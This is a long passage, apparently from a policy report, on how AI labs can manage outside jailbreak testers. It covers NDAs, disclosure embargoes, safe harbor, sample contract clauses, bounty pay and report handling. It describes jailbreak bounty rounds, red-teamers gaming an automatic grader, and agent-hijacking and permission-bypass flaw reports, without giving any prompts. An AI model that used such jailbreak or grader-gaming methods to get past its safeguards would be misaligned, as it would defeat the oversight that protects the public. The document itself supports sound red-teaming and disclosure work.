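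Their simulation of an organisation with about 1,000 employees produced around six insider incidents in 20 years. When employees became dissatisfied 50% more slowly and recovered 50% faster, incidents halved. But the researchers built the simulation so that only disgruntled employees attack. Reducing disgruntlement was therefore bound to reduce attacks, so the result isn't evidence that it would do so in a real organisation.

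A later article about this work, *Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence*, says the evidence is convincing enough for organisations to act on now. That seems too strong for the research on sabotage, although Greenberg's factory experiment gives better evidence that a careful explanation can reduce theft. Still, the article sensibly recommends combining sanctions with a confidential grievance procedure, and requiring investigators to look for evidence of a suspect's innocence as well as guilt.

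Neither approach has strong evidence behind it, but threats carry more risk when a tester would never have leaked anything. Sending that tester a helpful reply wastes half an hour, while a threat may create a new grievance. A lab still needs penalties, because some people misuse access without feeling wronged, as the group that gained access to Claude Mythos Preview apparently did.

### What differs for outsiders

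Few of the people in the 2005 study resemble external testers. About 77% were or had been full-time employees, and only 8% were contractors or consultants. Where Keeney and colleagues found worrying behaviour, someone in the workplace had noticed it 97% of the time. Most testers differ from these employees in at least four ways that probably matter:

- No manager sees them. A lab can read a tester's reports and emails and check their account activity, but it won't notice that they have stopped sleeping or had a bad month. It does usually have the complaint in writing, which is more than many employers get.
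- Many work for several labs. A tester who is angry with one lab may publish a jailbreak that also works on another lab's model. The second lab would have had no warning and no dispute that it could settle.
- They often have lawful ways to publish. Wiping an employer's server is a crime, while a tester can usually post an angry account of their treatment without breaking any law, and sometimes technical details too. This weakens the threat of punishment, but it also gives angry testers something to do that is much less harmful than releasing a working jailbreak.
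- Some have never signed anything. The lab has no NDA to enforce against them, and nobody has told them what to expect. They may have based their expectations on another lab's payments or a boast on social media.

A lab therefore knows less about its testers than an employer knows about its staff. It can't see most of the predispositions or personal stressors on the critical path, and it can do little about them. But it can control its own decisions and how it responds when someone objects to them.

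### What a complaint should lead to

A lab should respond to a complaint by looking for a remedy, and should not treat the tester as a suspect merely for complaining. Suppose the lab in the earlier example suspends all 54 flagged testers, and this stops two of the four leakers. If the suspensions provoke two of the other 50 into leaking, the lab has prevented no leaks overall and has lost the work of 54 people. Closing an account may also fail to stop its owner, as Microsoft found with Nightmare Eclipse.

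If the lab instead reads all 54 complaints and fixes what it can, it doesn't need to work out who the four leakers are. Some complaints will be wrong, and for those the lab may only need to explain why its decision stands. One or two people may still leak, but the lab will also find out about lost reports and bad decisions that affect testers who never complain.

The CERT researchers recommend formal grievance procedures and closer monitoring of employees who show warning signs. The monitoring advice fits labs less well. A lab has good reason to monitor everyone who can use a model without safeguards, whether or not they have complained, because the possible harm depends on their access. It should also investigate if a tester starts copying material they don't need for their work, since that is evidence of what they are doing and not just how they feel. Someone other than the person handling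 any complaint from that tester should run the investigation, or testers will learn that complaining gets them investigated.

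## Writing the terms: secrecy, the right to publish and legal protection

The terms a tester accepts at the start determine what they may say if things go wrong. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found only two large labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, with concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. Their terms vary widely. Someone who finds a biological jailbreak may have to keep it secret forever, while someone who finds a hacking jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 can publish it after agreeing a date with Anthropic.

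### The terms now in force

OpenAI ran its bounty for biological jailbreaks as a series of short campaigns until July, when OpenAI (2026) announced a permanent private programme. Accepted applicants "will sign a NDA", but the announcement doesn't describe what the NDA covers. The call for the April round, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), was clearer: "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." OpenAI (2025) had used the same sentence for GPT-5. The company may have narrowed the NDA in July or just shortened the announcement. It had added no detail by late October, so applicants can't tell which until they see the contract.

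Anthropic's CBRN bounty is just as strict. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote its ban on disclosing "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones) outside of the Program without express consent".

Anthropic has much looser terms for cyber jailbreaks. When it restored access to Fable 5, it opened a programme for them on HackerOne, a bounty platform. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA, report it to other affected companies and publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. The programme is unpaid and covers only one model.

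Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference, because Anthropic needed to show the US government that it could handle cyber jailbreaks. They may be right about the timing, but there is also a good reason to treat the two subjects differently. Companies can use the details of a hacking technique to defend themselves, for example by patching their software, and there is no equivalent fix for a nerve agent.

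Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that Google still encourages people to report jailbreaks in other ways. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's reporting buttons and found nowhere to explain how a jailbreak worked.

| Programme | Who can report a jailbreak | NDA | Publishing | Telling other labs |
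|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI bio bounty | Accepted applicants | Yes, with no known end date | Only with consent | Unclear |
| Anthropic CBRN bounty | Accepted applicants | Yes, even after a fix | Only with consent | Unclear |
| Anthropic cyber jailbreaks, Fable 5 | Anyone | No | After agreeing the timing | Allowed |
| Google, Meta, SpaceXAI | No formal programme | None | No agreed rules | No agreed rules |

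No lab appears to have loosened a jailbreak NDA since August. OpenAI's November changes concern rewards, as described in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). Anthropic has a new usage policy and new deadlines for flaws it finds in other companies' software, and both affect the choices below.

### Three ways to control publication

An indefinite NDA lets a lab sue or expel a tester who publishes, which should deter most people with a reputation and a career to protect. But it can't stop a tester from posting anonymously, and it doesn't bind someone who finds the same jailbreak independently and hasn't signed. If that person publishes, the first finder must stay quiet while a stranger gets the credit, which seems likely to cause resentment.

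An NDA that covers communications with the lab prohibits the safest way for testers to air a complaint, which is to publish the lab's messages. A tester angry enough to breach the NDA by publishing a rude email has less reason to keep other material confidential, including jailbreaks.

An expiring embargo requires the tester to keep a jailbreak secret until the lab fixes it or a set date arrives. This prevents the most dangerous kind of release, in which attackers learn of the jailbreak before the lab can act, and it gives the lab a deadline. The tester may resent a long delay but at least knows when it will end. The embargo fails if the jailbreak still works when the date arrives, or if the details are dangerous even after the fix.

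None of the jailbreak programmes above has a fixed deadline, but Anthropic sets one for other companies. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the time companies have to fix a software flaw from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting in January 2027. If a company doesn't answer, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days. It will normally wait 30 days after a patch before it publishes full technical details.

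Anthropic reasons that AI models can now help write fixes, and that a flaw one model finds is increasingly likely to be found again by someone else. The same is probably true of many jailbreaks. But the deadlines can be extended. Anthropic allows more time for systems that are hard to update. It also admits that some serious flaws it reported more than 90 days ago are still unpublished, and it is giving the companies concerned another 30 days.

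Under an agreement that sets publication timing but has no NDA, the tester keeps the right to publish and promises only to coordinate with the lab. This attracts people who refuse NDAs, and it suits findings that defenders can use. It does little to stop a tester who has lost patience from publishing early, although they may forfeit a reward or legal protection. It also fails when the lab never agrees to a date.

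In its bounty programme for ordinary security flaws, Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish, but asks them not to disclose even the existence of a flaw until it has confirmed in writing that they may. It sets itself no deadline for confirming, although it gives other companies 45 days. The right to publish is of very little use to a researcher who waits six months for that confirmation.

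### The case for lasting secrecy

A fix doesn't make every jailbreak safe to publish. Someone with the full prompt can look for a variation that gets around the fix. One poorly protected model elsewhere could also give attackers what they need, however quickly the other labs respond. Any dangerous answers the jailbreak produced stay dangerous after the fix.

Some jailbreaks also have no quick fix. Anthropic's draft scale for grading cyber jailbreaks allows a higher grade for one that exploits a fundamental ability of the model and will take a long time to patch. Publishing a CBRN jailbreak like that after a 90-day embargo would be reckless. The scale also gives the lowest discoverability score to a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, and the highest to one that is already public. Publishing a jailbreak can therefore make a moderate problem serious.

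Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who want narrower NDAs, cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak AI models for help with troubleshooting weapons, designing explosives and planning attacks. Some former members said they were willing to use chemical or biological weapons.

A permanent rule is also easier to follow. If testers may publish once it is safe, someone who knows a lot about prompts but little about chemistry has to decide which details are harmless. If they get it wrong, nobody can withdraw the information, whereas keeping a harmless prompt secret usually just makes the paper less interesting.

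These arguments are convincing reasons to withhold working CBRN prompts, dangerous answers and anything that would let a reader reconstruct them, but they don't justify hiding the fact that a tester jailbroke a model, how long the lab took to respond, or the contents of its emails.

### What broad NDAs cost

Much of the information a broad NDA covers would embarrass a lab if published but wouldn't help an attacker. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that a successful universal jailbreak hurts a lab's reputation because labs like to boast that their models survived outside testing. Under a permanent NDA, the public hears only about the tests a lab chooses to mention and can't find out how many others went badly.

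The NDAs may even hinder fixes. According to the paper, it is unclear whether a tester who reports a jailbreak to one lab may tell another lab whose model has the same weakness. A cautious tester would say nothing, and the second lab's model would stay vulnerable.

Some capable people may refuse to take part. On Hacker News, commenters on OpenAI's bounty for GPT-5.5 objected that it silenced participants, that participants had no recourse if OpenAI rejected a submission, and that people outside the programme had no responsible way to report a jailbreak. Katie Moussouris asks why anyone would sign an NDA to tell a company about its own flaws, especially when the company may not pay them.

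Forum comments are weak evidence, though, because complaining about an NDA is much easier than passing up a large prize. The bug hunters that Akgul and colleagues surveyed considered restrictive disclosure rules a much smaller problem than slow replies. But they had already chosen to take part in bounties, so the survey would miss anyone NDAs had put off entirely.

The number of people who stay away matters a lot, as some invented figures show. Suppose 100 people could find a serious jailbreak. With a broad NDA, 60 join the programme and 40 stay outside. Each member has a 0.5% chance of publishing a working prompt in a given year, and each outsider has a 2% chance. The expected number of releases is

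60 × 0.005 + 40 × 0.02 = 1.1 a year.

A narrower NDA attracts 80 people, but because it is less intimidating, each member's chance rises to 0.7%. The total falls slightly:

80 × 0.007 + 20 × 0.02 = 0.96.

If the narrower NDA had attracted only 65 people, the total would have risen to about 1.16. Nobody has measured these rates, so neither side can show that its preferred NDA leads to fewer leaks. Another advantage of the narrower NDA is that more people report what they find.

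### Whether publication forces repair

Supporters of full disclosure would say that all these arrangements give the company too much control. The security writer Bruce Schneier made the classic case in a 2007 essay. He argued that before researchers routinely published flaws, companies ignored private reports or threatened the people who sent them. Secrecy let companies treat insecurity as a public-relations problem, so they began fixing flaws only when researchers made the details public. Customers also can't judge a risk they haven't been told about.

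In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Krishnan and colleagues estimated that disclosure of a flaw made a software company that had not yet patched it nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment. However, faster patching doesn't prove that customers were safer overall, since attackers read the same disclosure.

AI labs may respond to publicity even if no one releases a prompt, as OpenAI seems to have done when the BBC asked about Mindgard's findings. A fixed deadline also puts pressure on a lab, as long as the tester is at least allowed to announce that the lab missed it.

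Publicity doesn't always get a jailbreak fixed, either. According to iGuRu.gr, the researcher behind the December complaint about Claude found that the same prompts still worked months after the jailbreak was first described, although Anthropic had marked it as resolved. If this is accurate, it is a strong argument against an NDA that covers "even resolved" jailbreaks. A tester bound by one could discover that a fix had failed and be allowed to tell only the company.

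### The Glasswing exception

Anthropic has shown that a lab can loosen an NDA without abandoning secrecy. Through Project Glasswing, about 50 large organisations use its restricted Mythos model to find flaws in important software. When the project began in April 2026, partners could not share their findings outside it. Quartz reports that the partners had asked for confidentiality because they worried about exposing sensitive findings and becoming targets if attackers knew they were involved.

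Under the original terms, a large bank that found a flaw in software also used by hundreds of smaller banks could not have freely warned them. American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* describes a letter in which Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, argued that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent cyber risks. He also urged OpenAI to make the same change to its own restricted cyber programme.

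Anthropic changed the terms in May, about six weeks after the launch. Partners may now share findings, tools and code with regulators, other companies, open-source maintainers and the public. They must still follow responsible-disclosure practice, which means allowing time for patches and leaving out details that attackers could use. Other people had also been pressing for the change, and Anthropic had begun telling partners about it before Gottheimer released his letter, so the letter alone can't explain it.

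Partners can share at their own discretion, which is the most useful part for anyone drafting an NDA. A tester who must ask permission each time depends on the lab to answer, and many testers complain that their messages go unanswered.

The comparison is imperfect because Glasswing partners find flaws in ordinary software, and the people they warn can usually install a patch. Partners such as Microsoft and JPMorgan also have far more bargaining power than a bounty hunter. But the case for warning other affected labs about a jailbreak is at least as strong, since each lab can protect its own model and there are only a few labs to tell.

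### What testers risk legally

Most testers are more likely to lose their account than to lose a lawsuit, because trying to get harmful answers from a model often breaks the lab's usage policy. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November, allows the company to limit, suspend or terminate a user's access even if it only suspects a violation. A ban can abruptly end a research project, and it stops the tester from checking whether a fix works.

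Computer-misuse law is a greater worry for people who access systems they aren't allowed to use. The main US law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or going beyond the access one has. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that people don't violate the second part merely by having an improper motive for obtaining information they are entitled to access. On that reading, someone who types a jailbreak into their own account is probably fairly safe, unlike someone who uses a contractor's login to reach an unreleased model.

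In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing, the department can change it, and testers in other countries face different laws.

Testers may also face a less obvious legal risk from copyright law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people from bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, and it is unsettled how far this applies to an AI model's safeguards. An exemption protects some good-faith security research, and in 2024 researchers asked for another to cover testing AI models for bias and other harmful behaviour. The US Copyright Office declined to recommend it, concluding that the obstacles the researchers described came from companies' control over their own platforms, not from section 1201. That is mildly reassuring about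 copyright, but testers still depend on the companies' terms.

### How far labs have adopted safe harbor

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asked labs to make a legal promise not to sue people for good-faith safety research that follows reasonable disclosure rules, and a technical promise not to suspend their accounts for it. Since malicious users could pretend to be researchers, the paper suggested that labs could offer a proper appeal against suspensions or have universities or other independent bodies vet people, which would also prevent labs from choosing their own critics.

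A follow-up, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), called for disclosure programmes that accept a much wider range of AI flaws and offer safe harbor. It also proposed standard reports that could reach every affected company.

Labs have adopted only part of this. Anthropic's cyber programme gives people a legitimate way to report one kind of jailbreak, and in July a group of universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT's coordination centre. But the safe harbor in Anthropic's main bounty policy, as of May 2026, would disappoint anyone hoping for the protection proposed in 2024:

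- Jailbreaks are outside the programme's scope. Anthropic invites people to email them instead, but it is doubtful that the safe harbor covers this work. An older policy that the bounty replaced, Anthropic (2026), explicitly excluded adversarial testing of models.
- The company promises not to take legal action. It makes no promise about account bans.
- It decides "in our sole determination" whether the researcher acted in good faith, so a researcher in a dispute with Anthropic has to rely on Anthropic's opinion of them.
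- Reports must be unconditional and free of threats. This rightly excludes extortion, but it could also worry a researcher who politely announces a publication date, as Anthropic does when it reports flaws to other companies.

A researcher might also break the rules by complaining. Posting that Anthropic has ignored their report for two months discloses that a flaw exists, which the policy asks researchers not to do without written confirmation. Anthropic would probably not sue over such a post, but a tester who already distrusts the company has little reason to count on that, and may complain anonymously or not report the next flaw.

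If Anthropic changes the policy, the old version rightly still applies to flaws that researchers have already reported. Many contracts don't include this protection.

### A sample set of clauses

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose NDAs that keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, allow a general account after a fix or a reasonable delay, and make exceptions for governments and other affected labs. The following clauses build on their proposal. A lawyer would need to adapt them, but a tester should be able to understand the final version without a lawyer's help.

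1. You may always say that you took part, when you sent a report, whether we answered, how we graded it and what we paid. You may publish our emails if you first remove prompts, harmful answers and the names of our staff.
2. You will keep working prompts, harmful answers and any details that would let a reader reconstruct them secret. For CBRN findings, this duty has no end date. For other findings, it ends 30 days after we fix the flaw, or 90 days after your report if we still haven't fixed it. We can extend this only if an outside coordinator agrees that publication would be dangerous.
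3. You may publish a general account once we have fixed the flaw, or 45 days after your report if that comes sooner. You may name the model and the type of harm, give your test results and say how long we took. Please send us the text seven days beforehand. We may ask you to cut dangerous details, but not criticism.
4. You may give a full report to a government body responsible for AI security, or for the type of weapon or crime involved, at any time and without asking us. Please use a secure channel.
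5. You may send the same report to any lab whose model you reasonably believe has the same flaw. We will not reduce your payment for this.
6. If we decide that your finding is not a flaw, you may publish it 14 days later, unless it contains CBRN material.
7. We will not sue you, report you to the police or close your account for testing that follows these rules, even if our usage policy would otherwise forbid it. If our automatic systems suspend your account, we will restore it within two working days. Telling us when you plan to publish does not count as a threat.
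8. If we change these terms, the old ones still apply to anything you have already reported.

The first clause does the most to prevent a complaint from turning into a leak. It lets an angry tester publish something true and embarrassing that won't help anyone build a weapon. A lab's lawyers will probably dislike it for that reason, but testers who never signed an NDA can already post their emails from the lab, and most labs can withstand occasional public criticism.

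The clause on rejected findings makes the lab's position consistent, since a company that calls a jailbreak harmless has no good reason to keep it secret. The CBRN exception is necessary because a lab can reject a report by mistake. Under this exception, a tester whose CBRN jailbreak was wrongly rejected still can't publish the prompt, but they can tell a government, warn other labs and complain in public about the rejection.

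The general account is the weakest point, because a skilled reader may learn something just from hearing which kind of technique worked, particularly if the jailbreak combines methods already public, as Barton-Cooper's did. The lab and the tester will sometimes disagree about whether a sentence gives too much away. For a CBRN finding, the tester should leave the disputed sentence out until someone independent has reviewed it.

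Invited experts need some extra restrictions because they may see unreleased models, a model's private reasoning or other companies' data. A lab can reasonably keep these confidential even when they have nothing to do with a jailbreak. It should put those duties in a separate part of the contract with their own end dates, such as the product's launch. Otherwise, an NDA meant to protect a launch date can stop experts from disclosing a safety problem for years after the launch.

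## Setting pay, credit and scope

Good publication terms give an unhappy tester something safe to say, but a lab would rather have fewer unhappy testers, and many complaints are about money. Labs reward outsiders in five main ways, sometimes in combination:

- A first-success prize goes to whoever breaks the model first. Someone who succeeds an hour later gets nothing.
- A bounty per finding pays for every new flaw that qualifies, so several hunters can earn money in the same round.
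- Contractors earn an hourly or weekly rate whether or not they find anything.
- Some testers get free access to a model and little else, as the Sora artists did.
- Others get nothing at all, including people who report cyber jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5.

### Current prices

In July 2026 OpenAI doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak in biology from $25,000 to $50,000. The announcement doesn't say whether a second person with a different jailbreak would earn the same amount. Anthropic's top reward for a universal jailbreak started at $15,000 in August 2024, according to *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, and rose to $25,000 in May 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a later rise to $35,000, with smaller sums for partial finds and free access to the model.

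Pogorelec reports that in November OpenAI raised its rewards for the worst software flaws, more than quadrupling the midpoints of its payment ranges on average. Well-written reports now earn a multiple of the basic sum, and regular bug hunters get loyalty bonuses.

| Programme | What it pays for | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI bio bounty | Universal jailbreaks | $50,000, with smaller awards at OpenAI's discretion |
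| Anthropic CBRN bounty | Universal jailbreaks | Up to $35,000 |
| Anthropic cyber programme, Fable 5 | Cyber jailbreaks | None |
| OpenAI safety bounty | Hijacked agents and similar failures, but not jailbreaks | From $250 |
| OpenAI security bounty | Critical software flaws | Up to $30,000, or $100,000 for exceptional ones and $172,000 with bonuses |

The top rewards are a poor guide to what people usually earn. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a forum post from mid-2026, notes that OpenAI's safety bounty had rewarded only six reports, and that the average reward over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. Its author thinks the most likely reason is that OpenAI's systems were already robust. But OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it accepted or why, so a bounty hunter who suspects the company of saving money can't check.

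### What past rounds paid

Anthropic has published enough about two rounds of testing to work out a rough hourly rate. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first. Of 800 applicants, Anthropic invited 405, and about 183 actively took part. They tried to get a protected model to answer ten questions about CBRN weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many of the questions the participant got the model to answer. Nobody got adequate answers to all ten.

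Anthropic paid $95,000 for an estimated 4,720 hours of work, or about $20 an hour. The 90% confidence interval for the hours (3,242 to 7,417) puts the rate between $13 and $29. Active participants averaged about $520 for 26 hours each. This pay is decent for a hobby but low for an experienced security consultant.

The second round was a public demonstration in February 2025, with eight levels of questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Anthropic offered no prize at first. Two days after opening, it offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Four people passed, and Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total. This averages about $15 per hour worked across all participants, 335 of whom received nothing.

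*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that in later tests of an improved system, red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious weakness, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. Better defences lower the chance of winning a prize, so if the prize stays the same, testers' expected pay falls. OpenAI has doubled its top reward for a jailbreak and Anthropic has more than doubled its own, but these increases may not have kept up with the difficulty.

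### Why a large prize can be poor pay

Suppose a lab offers $25,000 for the first success. Fifty equally skilled people enter, each works 40 hours, and there is a 60% chance that anyone succeeds. Each person's expected pay is

$25,000 × 0.6 ÷ 50 = $300, or $7.50 an hour.

Each entrant has a 1.2% chance of winning, and at least 49 of the 50 will earn nothing. If the lab also pays everyone a $2,000 stipend, expected pay rises to $2,300, or $57.50 an hour. The stipends cost the lab $100,000 even if nobody finds anything.

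A lab could reach the same hourly figure by raising the prize to about $192,000, as the table below shows.

| Offer | Expected pay per hour | Entrants who earn nothing | Certain cost | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 prize | $7.50 | At least 49 | $0 | $15,000 |
| $50,000 prize | $15 | At least 49 | $0 | $30,000 |
| $25,000 prize and $500 stipend | $20 | None | $25,000 | $40,000 |
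| $25,000 prize and $2,000 stipend | $57.50 | None | $100,000 | $115,000 |
| $191,667 prize | $57.50 | At least 49 | $0 | $115,000 |

The last two offers have the same expected cost and the same expected pay, but the huge prize leaves at least 49 people unpaid for a week's work. Equity theory would predict more resentment from the prize, since the winner may have worked no harder than anyone else. For a lab worried about grievances, the $500 stipend looks like better value than doubling the prize. It costs $10,000 more on average, and everyone gets paid.

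Real entrants differ in skill, and the best ones may reasonably expect much more than $7.50 an hour. Many would also take part for fun, as people did in Anthropic's demonstration before it had a prize. So low expected pay doesn't prove that testers feel exploited. Low pay matters more when the lab wants 40 hours of methodical work from someone who could be earning money elsewhere.

Some testers may take a stipend and do very little. More than half of the 405 people Anthropic invited to its first round never became active, though that took only 15 queries and three blocked attempts. If Anthropic had paid each invitee $2,000 on arrival, about $444,000 of the $810,000 would have gone to people who barely tried. A lab should instead pay the stipend for a short written account of what the tester tried. Failed attempts are useful too, because they show which defences held.

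### Rules that look unfair even when the pay is good

A tester can resent a $5,000 award if the rule behind it seems arbitrary. Under OpenAI's bio bounty, for example, smaller awards "may be granted for partial wins at our discretion", so someone who gets a model to answer four of five questions doesn't know whether to expect $20,000 or nothing. Anthropic's bounty for software flaws similarly offers a discretionary $100 for a report that only leads the company to add a warning to its documentation. A tester who considers the flaw serious may find $100 more insulting than no money.

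Labs want this freedom because people exploit fixed rules. In Anthropic's first round, a program scored each answer by how many expected technical details it contained. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as high as an unprotected model's. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful entrants mainly exploited the scoring. Some reworded the questions until they were nearly harmless, and others got the model to write extremely long answers that picked up more points. Anthropic believed many of the high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores suggested, though the entrants had done what the rules rewarded.

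Automatic scoring can also be wrong. In the public demonstration, the grading program failed to grade about 1% of submissions, and around 10% on one question. Anthropic later calculated that rerunning the grader would have changed the result for 0.26% of all submissions. That rate is low, but when only the first success wins $20,000, a single error could decide who gets the money. Anthropic checked for such errors by regrading submissions from the two people who had passed the seventh level but not the eighth.

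A reasonable compromise is for the lab to publish a minimum payment for each level of partial success and keep discretion only to pay more. It would sometimes overpay for a clever trick, but it could then change the rule for the next round.

All-or-nothing thresholds cause a related problem. OpenAI requires an attack that hijacks a user's agent to work at least 50% of the time. Engineers need to be able to reproduce a flaw to tell whether they have fixed it. But an attack that works 20% of the time has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.8¹⁰), which is enough for a criminal. A hunter who gets nothing for such an attack has a fair complaint. Paying less for less reliable attacks would be more sensible than paying nothing.

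Duplicates are harder to handle. Anthropic's bounty for software flaws pays only the first person whose report the company can reproduce, and pays once if several flaws have the same cause. The company also warns hunters that it is already reworking how Claude Code, its coding tool, asks permission to run commands. It will probably close new reports about bypassing that step as duplicates if the rework would fix them. A hunter could therefore be the first outsider to report a real flaw and still not be paid, because of internal work they can't see.

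A lab could split a single reward among everyone who reports the same jailbreak before it is fixed. This costs no more than paying only the first finder. If the lab paid for every duplicate in full, one finder could tell ten friends and they could all collect. Someone might still recruit friends to claim a larger share of a split reward, but that risk is manageable in a private programme, where the lab has vetted everyone.

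First-success prizes need more care, because the runner-up may have a different jailbreak that still works after the lab fixes the winner's. The lab needs that second report just as much, but a tester who won't be paid for it has little financial reason to submit it.

Labs often have to change scope because they replace their models every few months and have little use for new jailbreaks of a model they are about to retire. A lab can also discover that it chose its test questions badly. In Anthropic's first round, only four reports contained a successful jailbreak for the hardest question, while more than 30 did for the easiest. The company replaced half of the questions in its later programme. Even a sensible change may feel like cheating to a tester who has spent three weeks on the old questions.

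OpenAI handled its July change well. It kept GPT-5.5 in scope until 27 July, as promised, paid the higher reward for both the old and new models, and didn't make earlier applicants apply again. It was also fairly considerate when it raised its rewards in November, applying the new rates to reports it hadn't yet paid for and topping up awards from the previous 30 days. Someone paid just before those 30 days may be angry, but any cut-off would have this problem.

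Crediting testers costs a lab almost nothing. OpenAI offers to name people who report software flaws, or use their alias, in any advisory it publishes, but this doesn't help someone whose jailbreak never appears in an advisory. Labs have some good reasons to be discreet. A public credit may reveal that a dangerous jailbreak exists and help criminals identify whom to approach for it, and some testers want to stay anonymous. Anthropic named the winners of its public demonstration, which was easier because the whole event was public. When public credit is unsuitable, a lab could still give the tester a signed letter to show employers, with the date and severity of the finding.

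### Contract work and distressing material

Hourly pay removes the risk of working for nothing, but it makes contractors depend on the vendor for their next project. Prizes and bounties don't create that dependence, since most bounty hunters have other income.

The work can harm testers. *When Testing AI Tests Us* argues that red-teamers' unmet mental-health needs are "a critical workplace safety concern". To test a chatbot properly, people often have to talk to it as a malicious user would and try to draw out harmful replies. Someone testing safeguards against child abuse, for example, may have to write as an abuser for hours. The paper links particular mental-health harms to playing these roles, which differs from reading or watching disturbing material made by others.

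Bounty hunters can usually pick another subject or stop for the day, but contractors may worry that they will lose the next project if they refuse a subject. A lab that hires through a vendor should therefore write protections into the vendor's contract, such as the right to decline a subject without losing hours, paid breaks and access to counselling. Higher pay alone may make matters worse if it persuades people to continue when they would be better off stopping.

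Protecting contractors may do little to prevent leaks. Of the ten AI cases described earlier, only the one involving access to Claude Mythos Preview included someone at a contractor, and that group made no known complaint about pay or distress. The Sora artists did complain about unpaid work, but they were invited testers making videos. Contractors still need protection because the work can hurt them.

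### Whether higher pay keeps jailbreaks off the black market

Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) gives the usual argument for bounties, that they encourage hackers to report flaws instead of exploiting them. This seems to imply that a lab that pays too little will lose jailbreaks to criminals.

The $7.50 an hour in the example above affects whether someone starts looking for a jailbreak, but it matters little to a person who has already found one and cares about what it will fetch now. If that person thinks OpenAI has a 30% chance of accepting it for $50,000, reporting it is worth $15,000 on average, which is less than a criminal's offer of $20,000 in cash. If the chance were 60%, reporting would be worth $30,000, more than the criminal's offer. The lab could get the same result by doubling the prize, but it would be cheaper to make researchers more confident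 of being paid, through clear rules and a reputation for paying.

These numbers are invented, because reliable prices for black-market jailbreaks are hard to find. Many testers would also refuse to sell to a criminal at any price, and a larger bounty wouldn't change the mind of someone like Naceri, who gave valuable exploits away. The argument is strongest for people whom the programmes exclude. Someone who finds a biological jailbreak outside a private programme may have no paid way to report it. Anthropic has accepted reports of universal jailbreaks that people find on public forums, but its announcement mentions no reward. A larger bounty for members helps outsiders only if the lab also lets them join after they find something.

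A common objection to larger prizes is that they attract people who will contest every decision. Larger prizes do give people more reason to argue. If arguing gives a tester a 5% chance of overturning a rejection, it is worth $12.50 on average when the reward is $250 and $2,500 when it is $50,000. Large rewards may also attract a lot of worthless reports. *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026) describes how GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme. Bad reports can also lead to disputes, because each rejection gives somebody a reason to complain and staff who are busy with bad reports will answer good ones more slowly.

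Anthropic's demonstration shows how easily a large prize can lead to a close decision. Of the four entrants who passed every level, Anthropic judged that one had a universal jailbreak, one had a borderline case and two did not qualify as universal. One of those two still won the $10,000 prize for passing first. The other, along with the borderline entrant, had no claim to either prize under the rules, but Anthropic paid them $25,000 between them in recognition of their effort, which may have avoided two arguments. A lab with hundreds of borderline claims couldn't afford to be so generous, and would have to explain to most claimants why they were getting less than they had hoped.

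## Handling reports, disputes over severity and appeals

Once a tester has sent in a jailbreak, most of what they learn about a lab comes from how it handles that report. The table below lists the eight steps in handling a report. The deadlines in it are suggestions, chosen to fit the publication dates in the sample clauses above, because nobody has tested which deadlines work best for jailbreaks.

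| Step | What to tell the tester | By when | How it fails | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt | A reference number, with a copy of the report | At once | No channel accepts jailbreaks, or nobody reads it | Testers write to individual staff or post in public |
| Acknowledgement | Who is handling the report and when they will next write | Two working days, or the same day for CBRN | The automatic reply is the only reply | Reports a week old with no human answer |
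| Reproduction | Whether it worked, on which model and in how many attempts | 7 days | Staff try too few times or use another version | The tester can still do it after the lab says it can't |
| Grading | The grade, with a score for each criterion | 14 days | Staff apply rules the tester has never seen | Similar reports get different grades |
| Explanation | The reasons, and how to appeal | With the grade | The lab sends a form email | The tester asks the same question again |
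| Fix | The date of the fix, with an invitation to retest | The same day, or a progress report after 45 days | The fix is too narrow or too broad | A variation still works, or ordinary users complain |
| Credit | How the lab will name the tester | Before either side publishes | The lab names nobody, or the wrong person | The tester corrects the record in public |
| Publication | Which details to cut, and why | Within 7 days of getting the text | Nobody answers | The agreed date passes in silence |

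### Where reports get stuck

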